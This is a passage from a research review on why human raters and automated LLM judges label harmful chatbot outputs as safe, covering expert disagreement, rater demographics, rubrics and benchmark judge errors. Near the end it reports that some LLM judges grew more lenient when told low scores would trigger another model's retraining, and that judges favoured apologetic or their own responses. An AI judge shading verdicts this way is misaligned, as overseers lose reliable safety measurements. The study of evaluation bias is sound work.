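| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable users, scores for the same answers dropped from about 5, or "safe", to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For the least vulnerable, scores rose, especially for financial advice. If we treat the scores with profiles as correct, o3's ratings without profiles were too lenient for the most vulnerable users and slightly too severe for the least vulnerable.

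These errors can cancel out in an overall score. If 60% of the people who ask about money have low vulnerability, 30% have medium and 10% have high, the average score with profiles would be 5.1, so the score of 4.8 without them would seem a little strict. It would still overrate the safety of the advice by almost two points for the 10% of users most likely to be harmed.

Real users often mention something about themselves. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether this would solve the problem by adding one, three or five personal details to each question and collecting new answers. The scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but they were still about a point lower when o3 had the full profile than when it didn't. The results didn't differ significantly between the details that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users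 said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists were very similar.

Nobody has checked o3's scores against those of human experts, as Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge. Without expert labels, we can't say how much of the two-point drop corrected a lenient score and how much was an overreaction to a profile full of problems. Some drop was to be expected, because the researchers had asked for profiles of vulnerable people and told o3 to judge the answers with those people in mind. Doctors or financial advisers might lower their scores by more or less. The experiment does show that even a rater who knows the subject well needs information about the user to judge some advice.

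### Criteria for each case

Evaluators can also write separate criteria for each prompt, so that raters look for particular content instead of forming a general impression. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 harmful requests in *GuidedBench*. For each request, they listed the things and steps a response would have to contain to really help a wrongdoer, averaging 4.3 items per request. Six safety experts reviewed the lists. An automated judge then checked each response for the listed items, and the share it found became the harm score.

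The scores depended much less on which language model did the judging. The average variance between three automated judges was 0.008, compared with 0.043 to 0.045 for three existing methods that also used language models, a reduction of about 82%. Huang and colleagues' headline figure of at least 76% comes from a comparison with one component of an existing method.

Some of that reduction probably comes from how the scores are calculated. If one of three judges disagrees on a yes-or-no verdict, the scores might be 0, 0 and 1. If one disagrees about a single item on a list of four, the scores might be 0, 0 and 0.25, which have a sixteenth of the variance. Huang and colleagues found that two of the existing methods mostly gave scores near the extremes, even though they allowed intermediate ones. Scores from their own method were spread more evenly, so a disagreement over one item added less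 variance.

The criteria mostly lowered harm scores, because responses that sounded harmful often contained little that a wrongdoer could use. Huang and colleagues looked at responses that had failed in recognisable ways, such as misunderstanding the request or merely rephrasing it. With the new criteria, the automated judge wrongly counted 4% to 9% of them as harmful, depending on the type of failure. The existing methods based on language models wrongly counted 10% to 64%, so they were too severe by these criteria.

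Earlier automated judges were sometimes too lenient, classifying responses as harmless when they contained harmful content along with safety disclaimers or an educational tone. A disclaimer should have less effect on a judge with a checklist, which only has to check whether the response contains the listed content. Human raters might benefit in the same way, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that.

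A checklist can itself cause leniency if it leaves something out. Huang and colleagues deliberately limited their lists to what was essential for the wrongdoer's purpose, so a response with a different but dangerous detail could score zero. Two experts labelled 700 examples and agreed with the automated judges on 89% to 97% of them, depending on the expert and the judge. These figures don't show whether the disagreements were mostly missed harms or false alarms.

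Li and colleagues, who wrote specifications for 84 categories of harm, also tested whether criteria for individual prompts worked better. They had three language models judge 236 responses that people had already labelled. Each judge worked with general instructions, with the specification for the relevant category, and with a rubric for the particular prompt. The table shows how many responses each judge labelled differently from the human label.

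| Judge | General instructions | Category specification | Prompt rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 30 | 31 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | 36 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46 | 41 | 25 |

The category specifications made almost no difference, but the rubrics for individual prompts removed about a third to two-thirds of the disagreements. Perhaps the judges already had a roughly correct general standard of harm, and the rubrics helped them apply it to a particular response. Hy3 improved most, but it had written the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage.

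These results don't show whether the rubrics reduced leniency, because Li and colleagues published only overall agreement, which combines missed harms with false alarms. Each rubric listed exemptions, such as neutral discussion of a dangerous subject, to prevent false alarms, so much of the improvement may have come from reducing those. People also may not benefit as much as language models did. The rubrics averaged about 4,000 characters, and a crowdworker rating hundreds of outputs may not read one that long every time.

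### The missing randomised experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to judge harmful model outputs with or without guidance. *BIASX* comes closest, but its participants all had definitions and training, and they judged posts written by people. Chi and colleagues gave all of their lay raters a rubric, and the raters still missed 40% of the chatbots' endorsements. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether they would have missed more without the rubric.

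A suitable experiment would start with harmful and safe outputs that experts had already labelled. Some of the harms should be plain from the wording, such as threats, and others should depend on a fact that most people don't know. Lay raters would then judge the same outputs under one of five conditions, assigned at random:

- only the question of whether the output is harmful
- a written standard that defines harm and says how sure a rater must be before flagging an output
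- background facts about the subject
- both the standard and the facts
- a warning that raters tend to be too lenient.

The facts given to raters mustn't reveal the answer the way the explanations in *BIASX* did. Researchers can prevent this by attaching the same facts to a harmful output and a safe one. For example, a note on which fruits are poisonous to dogs could accompany both advice to feed a dog grapes and advice to feed it blueberries. Raters who don't receive the facts should read an irrelevant text of the same length, so that all groups spend a similar amount of time on each output. All groups should also get the same amount of practice, since McCusker and Hauenstein found that practice alone improves accuracy.

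The researchers would compare d′ and c between the groups, separately for each type of harm. If lay raters are lenient because they lack knowledge, giving them the facts should raise d′ for bad advice about dogs and make no difference for threats. If they understand the danger but demand too much certainty, giving them the written standard should lower c for both. Results from personnel psychology suggest that a warning about leniency would probably also lower c without raising d′. If raters given both the facts and the standard still passed many harmful outputs, carelessness or sincere disagreement with the experts would be the more likely cause.

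Such a study wouldn't need an unusually large number of people. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false-safe rate from 40% to 30% would require about 350 verdicts on harmful outputs in each group if every verdict were independent. But one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. If each rater judges 20 harmful outputs, and differences between raters account for a tenth of the variation, each group needs about 1,000 verdicts, or roughly 50 people. Five groups would take about 250 people, well below the 454 in *BIASX*. The expert labels would be harder to obtain, because the study would need more than ten outputs of each type to represent a whole category of harm.

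## When experts disagree about what is harmful

Reference labels usually come from experts, but two equally qualified experts may label the same output differently. A rater can then look lenient compared with one expert and accurate compared with the other.

In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), two experts used the same written protocol to score chatbots' replies to people who might be in a mental health crisis, from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Their scores were within one point of each other 95.3% of the time, but one expert gave the higher score in 33.2% of cases and the lower score in 6.8%. A lay rater who gave the same scores as the more generous expert would count as lenient if the other expert's scores were the reference.

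Whether the study's automated judge, a small OpenAI model, tended to score replies too high or too low depended on which expert it was compared with. It scored replies higher than one expert did more often than lower (27.2% against 16.0%), but lower than the other expert did more often than higher (25.4% against 19.8%).

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues studied expert disagreement in more depth. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, and varied how serious each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models each generated 90 responses. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the rubric in a 90-minute session, then separately rated all 360 responses without knowing which model had written them.

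Each response received eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Two measured how severe any harm could be and how likely it was. The other six measured quality, including empathy and "boundaries", which covered how clearly the response explained an AI's limits and advised professional help when the user needed it.

The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight categories. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between responses rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise these figures only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

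In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another wanted responses that would lead people to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know. The table shows some of their average scores.

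| | Safety-first psychiatrist | Engagement-focused psychiatrist | Culture-focused psychiatrist | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |

The widest gap, 1.69 points, was on boundaries. The culture-focused psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that both views are clinically defensible and that neither psychiatrist had misunderstood the rubric.

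The rubric may have widened the gap, though. A 2 meant a response had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care. A response that recommended seeing a doctor but never mentioned being an AI fit neither description, so each psychiatrist had to decide whether the recommendation or the missing disclaimer mattered more. Separate questions about the two would probably have produced more agreement about what the responses contained, but not necessarily about whether a missing disclaimer is a serious fault.

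None of the three was consistently lenient or severe. The culture-focused psychiatrist was the strictest on boundaries and empathy but gave the most favourable harm scores. The rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, although Jafari and colleagues interpret this psychiatrist's high scores as a sign of seeing more danger. The engagement-focused psychiatrist was the strictest about harm. Adjusting the scores as if each rater had one constant severity would therefore make some of them less accurate.

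The correlations on harm are low partly because most of the responses seemed safe. Average harm scores were between 3.9 and 4.8, and when responses differ little, even small disagreements produce a low intraclass correlation. The psychiatrists' scores for severity of harm deviated by only about half a point on average. But a safety evaluation has to pick out the few dangerous responses, and the correlations suggest that these psychiatrists would often pick different ones.

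Suicide and self-harm were among the topics the psychiatrists disagreed about most. The average deviation was 0.60 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and for those about hallucinations, the highest of any topic. It was 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest. This 0.14-point range is small, but seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm.

The researchers chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, so a typical panel might agree more. Each psychiatrist also rated every response only once, so the study can't show how often they would have rated the same response differently a second time.

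### How far a shared rubric can help

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped, because agreement would have required someone to give up their clinical philosophy. According to Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, they also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and the psychiatrists split almost evenly in their ratings of safety, empathy and correctness.

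Clinicians in another study agreed much more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at varying risk of suicide, with three clinicians per conversation. They worked through 30 specific items instead of forming an overall impression. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.15 overall for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists.

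The specific items probably explain part of the difference. But these clinicians also worked for the same company, trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their rubric had settled some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. For example, failing to offer crisis resources to a user who needed them counted as high potential for harm, even if a clinician had a different view of when to offer them. The clinicians could apply this standard consistently, but experts elsewhere might not accept it.

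Even so, the clinicians disagreed 25% of the time. They disagreed more often, 34% of the time, about whether a chatbot had guided the user to human care. The most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. The scoring rule may be partly responsible. A single serious fault was enough for the worst rating, so two clinicians who disagreed on only one item could still give the best and worst ratings.

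Experts seem to agree more about how much danger a user is in than about what a chatbot should do. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently rated the suicide risk in 20 posts on a four-level scale and never differed by more than one level. They disagree more about where ordinary distress becomes a crisis. Four experts sorted 206 messages for Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, and when one expert labeled a message an anxiety crisis, there was about a 50% chance that another would label it "no crisis".

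Expert labels are uncertain elsewhere in medicine too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed physicians' verdicts on chatbots' answers to health questions. Its statistical model left 81.8% of the variation in the labels unexplained, and adding the questions' theme and category didn't explain any more of it. Some of the unexplained variation may be carelessness, and some may be real differences of judgement about particular cases.

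### Raters' age, gender and ethnicity

Lay raters' views of harm vary with their age, gender and race. In *Intersecting Demographics*, Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023) asked 252 people to look for safety risks in 1,340 chatbot conversations, and found that these demographic groups differed in how readily they reported risks.

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 crowdworkers rate 1,000 AI-generated images from prompts designed to draw out violent, sexual or biased content. The crowdworkers gave each image two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful they found it and one for how harmful they thought others would find it.

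| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

If Black raters supplied the reference labels, White raters would be 0.39 points too lenient on the first question but only 0.19 on the second. The gap between women and men also shrinks, from 0.21 to 0.08. Some of the apparent leniency of White and male raters therefore depends on whose harm they have in mind.

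The usual pattern reversed for one image whose prompt involved a racial slur. Every Black rater chose "safe" and everyone else chose "unsafe". The difference between women's and men's scores hardly changed when the researchers removed sexual and gender-related images, so women's higher scores were not just a reaction to images of women.

Groups' scores can also differ because they use the scale differently. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared crowdworkers' scores with experts' verdicts of safe or unsafe. Ideally, a higher score makes an unsafe verdict more likely. Among East Asian raters, the likelihood of an unsafe verdict didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3, but these raters separated clearly safe images from clearly unsafe ones about as well as other groups did. If one group gives an image a 2 and another gives it a 3, they may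 still agree about how harmful it is.

Agreement with experts is also hard to interpret. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that Black raters' judgements of bias were closer than other groups' were to those of raters who applied a safety policy. This might mean that the other groups overlooked bias. But the researchers didn't know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether those raters' judgements reflected knowledge of the policy or personal experience.

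### What fixed categories leave out

Wang and colleagues also let raters explain their ratings, and collected 5,372 comments. Many described reactions that the categories of violent, sexual and biased content didn't cover. For instance, raters found distorted faces frightening, and sometimes thought a glitch meant the person in the picture was in pain. Some objected to the prompt even when they considered the image harmless, although they were told to focus on the image.

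The comments also show why a label can be hard to interpret. One image showed a sleeping man covered in red paint, and 28 raters marked it as violent. Some raters commented that it was paint but that people who saw the image without the description would think it was blood. They had understood the picture and were worried about how others might see it.

Other raters flagged nudity but not a stereotype in the same image, apparently because they considered the nudity more important. An evaluator who counted only labels for bias would record a missed harm, even if the rater had noticed the stereotype. The comments can't show how common such cases are, because commenting was optional and a third of the raters left none.

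### A mistake or a different standard?

A label that is more lenient than an expert's can be viewed as an error or as a possibly legitimate standard, and which view is right depends on the kind of harm. Evaluators should correct an error through training, better instructions or more reliable raters, but they lose a legitimate standard when they average it with the other labels. Jafari and colleagues take the second view of their psychiatrists' disagreements.

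Suppose a chatbot tells an adult that 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe, which is twice the usual maximum. A lay rater who passes this answer probably doesn't know the limit and would change the verdict after reading the packet. No school of medical thought recommends the higher dose, so treating the verdict as a valuable perspective would only preserve the rater's mistake. Two doctors should both call the answer unsafe, though they might disagree about whether it deserves a 1 or a 2, since they may differ on how likely people are to follow it.

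Suppose a user says that life feels pointless and that they don't want a helpline number. One reply gives the number anyway and urges the user to call. Another asks directly about suicidal thoughts, keeps the conversation going and saves the number for later. A clinician who puts safety first might fail the second reply, while one who worries that the user will stop talking might fail the first. Both clinicians understand the replies, and telling them more about suicide helplines probably wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

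A rubric can settle a disagreement between experts by taking a side. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, using criteria developed with 12 clinicians. Sometimes a chatbot, in its written reasoning, noted a risk but skipped or postponed a step the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. An automated judge failed 68% of these replies. A clinician who gave more weight to the refusal might pass many of them, and would look lenient by the rubric's standard.

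Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained on the average can learn a standard that none of the experts holds. Jafari and colleagues' safety-first psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 for boundaries, and the culture-focused psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. The average for those 163 is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice, and neither psychiatrist had described the responses that way.

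However, a coherent standard can still be wrong. It is partly a factual question whether urging reluctant users to call a helpline saves more lives than it loses by driving people away. Clinicians have little evidence to go on, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Some apparent differences in philosophy may therefore be shared ignorance about what works. If good studies answered the question, clinicians who ignored the answer would be making a mistake, much like the rater who doesn't know the safe dose of paracetamol.

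Raters can also make ordinary mistakes on contested topics. A rater might pass the gentler reply because they overlooked a remark about saving up pills. That is an error even if other raters have good reasons for passing the same reply, so evaluators have to ask raters for their reasons.

"Leniency bias" is the right description when the reference label rests on a checkable fact or on a written rule that raters were told to apply. It fits less well when raters had no rule. Mishra and colleagues distinguish raters who follow set guidelines from those who report their own perception of harm. Raters asked only for their own view haven't made a mistake by departing from a company policy they never saw, though they can still be wrong about a fact, such as the dose of a drug.

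When experts disagree, an evaluator can compare the rater with each expert separately. A rater who regularly passes outputs that even the most permissive expert would fail is lenient by every expert's standard. If the rater's verdicts fall within the experts' range, calling them biased means siding with some experts over others.

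## Lenient labels in safety benchmarks and automated judges

Few researchers who publish a safety benchmark set out to measure leniency, but many describe how they settled doubtful cases and how often their automated judge was wrong. These details show several ways harmful outputs are labeled safe, even when the raters are careful.

### Ties and cut-offs

Annotators need a default label for responses they can't classify as harmful or non-harmful. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would translate, summarise or extend harmful text supplied by users. Two doctoral researchers in computer science labelled 600 of the responses. Fewer than 1%, such as a sentence telling someone to go back to a particular region, were ambiguous without more context. The annotators labelled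 these non-harmful and called this the "more conservative approach".

Chu and colleagues wanted to show that models often produce harmful text, so labeling outputs safe by default was the conservative choice and kept them from exaggerating. A company trying to show that its model is safe would need to label outputs harmful by default to be equally cautious.

The rule affected at most a handful of the 600 labels, so it hardly matters in this study. It would matter more for a safer model. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are plainly harmful and another 10 are ambiguous, the reported rate is 1% or 2%, depending on whether ambiguous outputs are labeled harmful by default.

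The two annotators also disagreed when one didn't know an obscure harmful term. They could settle those cases by talking, but they would have overlooked a term that neither knew.

A cut-off on a rating scale can have the same effect as a lenient default. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 language models and looked for traits that appeared together unusually often, such as Jewish characters working in finance. They asked 247 lay raters in Britain whether these links reinforced harmful stereotypes. About eight raters scored each link from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a link counted as harmful only if its median rating was at least 4. If four raters choose 4 and four choose 3, the median is 3.5 and the link counts as benign, although half the raters thought it harmful and nobody disagreed.

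Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that this rule under-counts harm. The strictness makes their main finding more convincing, since all 23 models produced harmful links even by this standard. But it also makes the overall share of harmful links, 15%, a poor estimate of how many links people object to.

### The less harmful of two responses

In 2022, Anthropic released a dataset of human preferences that developers have since used to train more than 200 models. For part of it, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into saying something harmful, then picked the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm. The dataset records the other response as the preferred, "harmless" choice.

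Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random tenth of these preferred responses, about 4,200. They judged 43.7% to be harmful and preferred only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. Only 11.8% were what a developer would want, such as a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of why the subject was harmful.

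The crowdworkers were asked which response was less harmful and may have answered correctly every time, so they weren't necessarily lenient. The leniency comes in later, when somebody treats "less harmful" as "harmless", as a common training recipe does. Chehbouni and colleagues followed this recipe in an experiment, first training models to imitate the preferred responses and then teaching them to favour one response over another. During the first stage, a harmful response that was preferred to a worse one serves as an example of good behaviour.

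The 43.7% figure may be somewhat too high, because the auditors accepted the crowdworkers' ideas about what was harmful, and some of those ideas were odd. One crowdworker tried to provoke the model by asking what it would write with alphabet soup. A straightforward answer is harmless, but it doesn't fit the auditors' description of an acceptable response, which required the model to refuse or explain the harm.

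### When a correct judge looks too strict

Testing an automated judge against lenient human labels favours lenient judges. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and that human raters miss 80 of them but raise no false alarms. A developer uses the raters' labels to compare two judges, one that is always right and one that makes the same mistakes as the raters. The first judge agrees with the labels on 92% of responses and the second on 100%, so the less accurate judge gets the higher score.

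| | Judge that is always right | Judge that copies the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Agreement with the raters' labels | 92% | 100% |
| Apparent false-alarm rate | 9% | 0% |
| True false-safe rate | 0% | 40% |

The developer would pick the second judge, or might keep the first and make it worse by raising its threshold until it stopped flagging the 80 disputed responses. Anthropic's preferred responses would be an even more misleading test. If a developer used them as examples of safe text, a judge whose labels matched those of Chehbouni and colleagues would flag 43.7% of them and seem to have a high false-alarm rate.

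A milder version of this happened with a single expert. *aipsy-judge* compared three automated judges with a psychologist who had scored the same chatbot messages from 0 to 5. On the safety of advice, the psychologist's scores averaged 1.04 points higher than Claude's and 0.75 higher than GPT-5's, but were almost the same as Gemini's. This made Claude and GPT-5 look too strict, but the psychologist had admitted to being relaxed about advice and considering it safe until it named a specific dosage. One message about coming off sertraline, an antidepressant, got a 5 from the psychologist and a 1 or 2 from the judges.

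The developers decided that the psychologist was too permissive here and leaned towards the stricter judges when they built their own. That is reasonable for a tool meant to catch danger, but it means they measured the judges against a standard the judges had helped to set. The comparison also covered only about 24 messages.

Researchers also commonly check whether people agree with a judge's results. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, for example, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether responses were safe and reported that human annotation supported the scores. Such checks are harder to interpret when people disagree with the judge more in one direction than in the other. Suppose reviewers change 11% of a judge's "harmful" verdicts to "safe" but only 2% of its "safe" verdicts to "harmful". The judge may be too strict, but reviewers who overlook harm would produce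 the same pattern by removing correct flags.

The two percentages don't show whether the reviewers found less harm than the judge, because that depends on how many responses the judge flagged. If the judge flagged 300 of 1,000 responses, the reviewers removed 33 flags (11%) and added 14 (2% of the unflagged responses). If it flagged only 100, they removed 11 and added 18, so they found more harm than the judge. To find out who was wrong, an evaluator needs better evidence about the disputed responses, such as the verdict of a specialist who doesn't know which label came from the judge.

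### Two benchmarks that checked their judges

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models give harmful responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its automated judge, an ensemble of language models, passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as harmful. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of −0.3, so the judge was biased towards severity. Maple and colleagues tuned it that way because they considered missed harm the more dangerous error.

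The reference labels for this test were weak. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88), but only one person labelled each of the other 819. If those labels were lenient, some of the judge's apparent false alarms were correct. The nine agreed less well on the two questions behind the verdict: whether a response treated dangerous behaviour as acceptable (0.54) and whether it provided practical help (0.63). Different answers to these questions can lead to the same verdict, so some people who agreed on a verdict disagreed about what was wrong with the response.

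The published error rates also can't have held in the benchmark. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of harmful ones must flag at least 37.9% of any mixture of the two. In the benchmark, the judge flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks and 11.08% of responses to the original prompts. Its false-alarm rate there must have been much lower, perhaps because more of the responses were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Its false-safe rate may have been different too, but nobody has measured it. Correcting the benchmark's scores with the published error rates would give a negative number of harmful responses.

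*PowerBench* reports no harmfulness score because its judge missed all six responses, out of 60, that most annotators considered harmful. It does report how often models refused requests. On refusals, the judge agreed with the annotators on 88% of the same 60 responses and caught 93% of the refusals. Evaluators therefore have to check a judge separately on each question it answers.

The judge's instructions, which were to count a response as harmful only if the harm was "unambiguous and non-minimal", may have contributed to its leniency. But the annotators had the same instructions and still found six harmful responses.

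*PowerBench* also tested five other candidate judges. The best at recognising harm, GPT-5.4-nano, reached a kappa of 0.47 with the annotators' majority, while three of the others did no better than chance. A panel of three judges that included GPT-5.4-nano did worse than GPT-5.4-nano alone, scoring 0, because a majority vote discards any harm that only one judge detects.

### What makes automated judges lenient

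Kotte calls an automated judge lenient if it has a high false-safe rate and a low false-alarm rate. Zephyr, for example, had rates of 0.729 and 0.031 for offensive tweets. Kotte also tried to fix the models' errors by changing the prompt. Adding language about safety and avoiding harm didn't make Zephyr stricter, and the share of tweets it labeled hateful fell from 43.0% to 40.4%.

Letting Zephyr reason briefly before answering worked better, cutting its false-safe rate for hate speech from 32% to 20%. The published totals imply that its false-alarm rate also fell slightly, from 24% to 22%. But the same change slightly raised the other two models' false-safe rates, so evaluators can't assume it will help.

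Average scores can make judges look more alike than they are. The three judges in *aipsy-judge* scored the same 3,000 messages, and their averages were within a point of each other. The table also shows how often each judge gave a message a failing score on three aspects of safety.

| Judge | Average score | Failed on handling a crisis | Failed on keeping boundaries | Failed on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
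| Gemini | 4.56 | 9.7% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.05 | 26.7% | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| Claude | 3.67 | 30.8% | 19.5% | 15.3% |

Gemini gave failing scores to about a third as many messages as Claude did on handling a crisis, and a tenth as many on advice. The psychologist's scores suggest that Gemini was too lenient about crises. It scored the chatbots' crisis handling 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did, while GPT-5 and Claude scored it slightly lower. In one conversation where a user was in immediate danger of self-harm, Gemini gave a 5 to a response that was warm but didn't offer crisis resources or involve a parent who was there.

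Gemini's leniency was in rating the quality of the chatbots' replies, not in recognising danger, since it detected a crisis in 9.8% of messages, compared with 6.9% for the psychologist. This evidence is thin, because only about 11 messages were scored for crisis handling. The psychologist had also helped design the test, and the company that ran it was building a competing judge.

The company also reports that Gemini was biased towards its own messages, scoring them 0.99 points above the average of the other two judges. The overall averages imply that Gemini also scored the other models' messages about 0.6 points higher than the other judges did, so its bias towards its own messages was closer to 0.4 points.

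The same calculation casts doubt on the claim that Claude showed no favouritism. Claude judged its own messages 0.12 points more harshly than the other judges did, but it judged everyone else's about 0.9 points more harshly. Claude may have favoured its own style, or its messages may have been good enough that the judges had little to disagree about.

An apology can make a harmful response look safer to an automated judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models, now about two years old, as judges of misinformation, self-harm and other dangers. In one test, the judges compared a response with a copy that began by apologising for being unable to answer and then gave the same answer. The two were equally harmful, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy as safer more often than the original by 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o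 did so by 83. Command R Plus nearly always called a tie, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology.

The effect was much weaker when the judges compared responses from two different models, as they would in practice. Adding apologies to one model's responses then raised its share of wins by at most 15 points, while changing the order of the responses shifted results by up to 29 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suspect that judges associate apologies with safety because models usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request. The judges only made comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have called an apologetic harmful response safe.

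Chu and colleagues tested four automated filters and found that mixing harmful passages with longer harmless ones cut detection rates by at least 25 percentage points.

Human raters tend to give higher scores when the ratings have consequences for the person they rate, and automated judges may do something similar. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three models judged a fixed set of 1,520 responses. Some prompts included a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote the responses. The largest change came when DeepSeek-R1 was told that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. It flagged 23.3% of a set of borderline harmful responses, compared with 33.1% without that sentence.

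Another judge, Qwen2.5, became more lenient when told that low scores would lead to retraining. It flagged 32.7% of borderline harmful responses, down from 38.7%, and 7.3% of safe ones, down from 10.0%. Its ability to tell the two apart (d′) stayed at 1.0, while its threshold for flagging (c) rose from about 0.8 to 0.95.

The pattern is less consistent than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They count 58 of 72 comparisons as evidence of leniency, but that total includes comparisons in which nothing changed. Some judges also couldn't have become noticeably more lenient about plain refusals, because they had flagged almost none of them. Still, the effect would be hard to spot in practice. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of its 4,560 judgements.

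Judges can be lenient about some subjects and severe about others. Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 models that had written the stories to rate the stereotypes that the lay raters had rated. Compared with people, the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, but overrated the harm of gender stereotypes. Models from different companies shared this pattern, so replacing one company's judge with another's might not remove it.

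### How leniency can reverse a ranking

If raters or judges are more lenient about some harms than others, the more dangerous of two models can look safer. Suppose 10% of Model X's outputs are harmful, all of them plain threats and insults, and 12% of Model Y's outputs are harmful, all of them technical mistakes such as wrong doses of medicine. If raters catch 90% of the plain harms and 40% of the technical ones, and raise no false alarms, they will label 9% of Model X's outputs harmful but only 4.8% of Model Y's.

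| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are harmful | 10% | 12% |
| Share of harmful outputs that raters catch | 90% | 40% |
| Harmful outputs reported | 9% | 4.8% |

Model Y appears about half as harmful as Model X, although it is actually worse. With 1,000 outputs from each model, the gap is already too large to be a plausible result of chance, so rating more outputs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. False alarms don't necessarily change the order. If raters also flagged 5% of each model's safe outputs, they would report harm rates of 13.5% for X and 9.2% for Y.

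Equal leniency towards both models wouldn't reverse the ranking. If raters caught 60% of each model's harmful outputs, they would report 6% for X instead of 10%, and 7.2% for Y instead of 12%, so X would still rank as safer. Y looks safer only if the share of its harmful outputs that raters catch is less than five-sixths of the share they catch for X. Since they catch 90% of X's, the ranking reverses if they catch less than 75% of Y's.

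Y would look safer than X if more than 30% of its harmful outputs were technical and the rest were plain. At 30%, raters would catch 75% of Y's harmful outputs and report 9% for both models.

Grading models relative to one another doesn't solve the problem. Maple and colleagues divide each model's rate of harmful responses by a reference model's rate, and they expect this to remove some of the error that all models share. They acknowledge that the judge's errors may differ between models. Dividing 9% and 4.8% by the same number leaves them in the same order, so Y would still get the better grade.

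The same mistake can affect a developer who compares two versions of one model. Suppose 6% of the old version's outputs are plainly harmful and another 6% are harmful in technical ways. Training the model to stop insulting people cuts the plain harms to 1%, but the new version gives more medical advice and its technical harms rise to 12%. Raters with the catch rates above would report that harmful outputs fell from 7.8% to 5.7%, when they actually rose from 12% to 13%.

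## Correcting for leniency in a safety evaluation

It is best to deal with leniency before rating begins, because a statistical correction can fix a total afterwards but can't show which outputs the raters got wrong.

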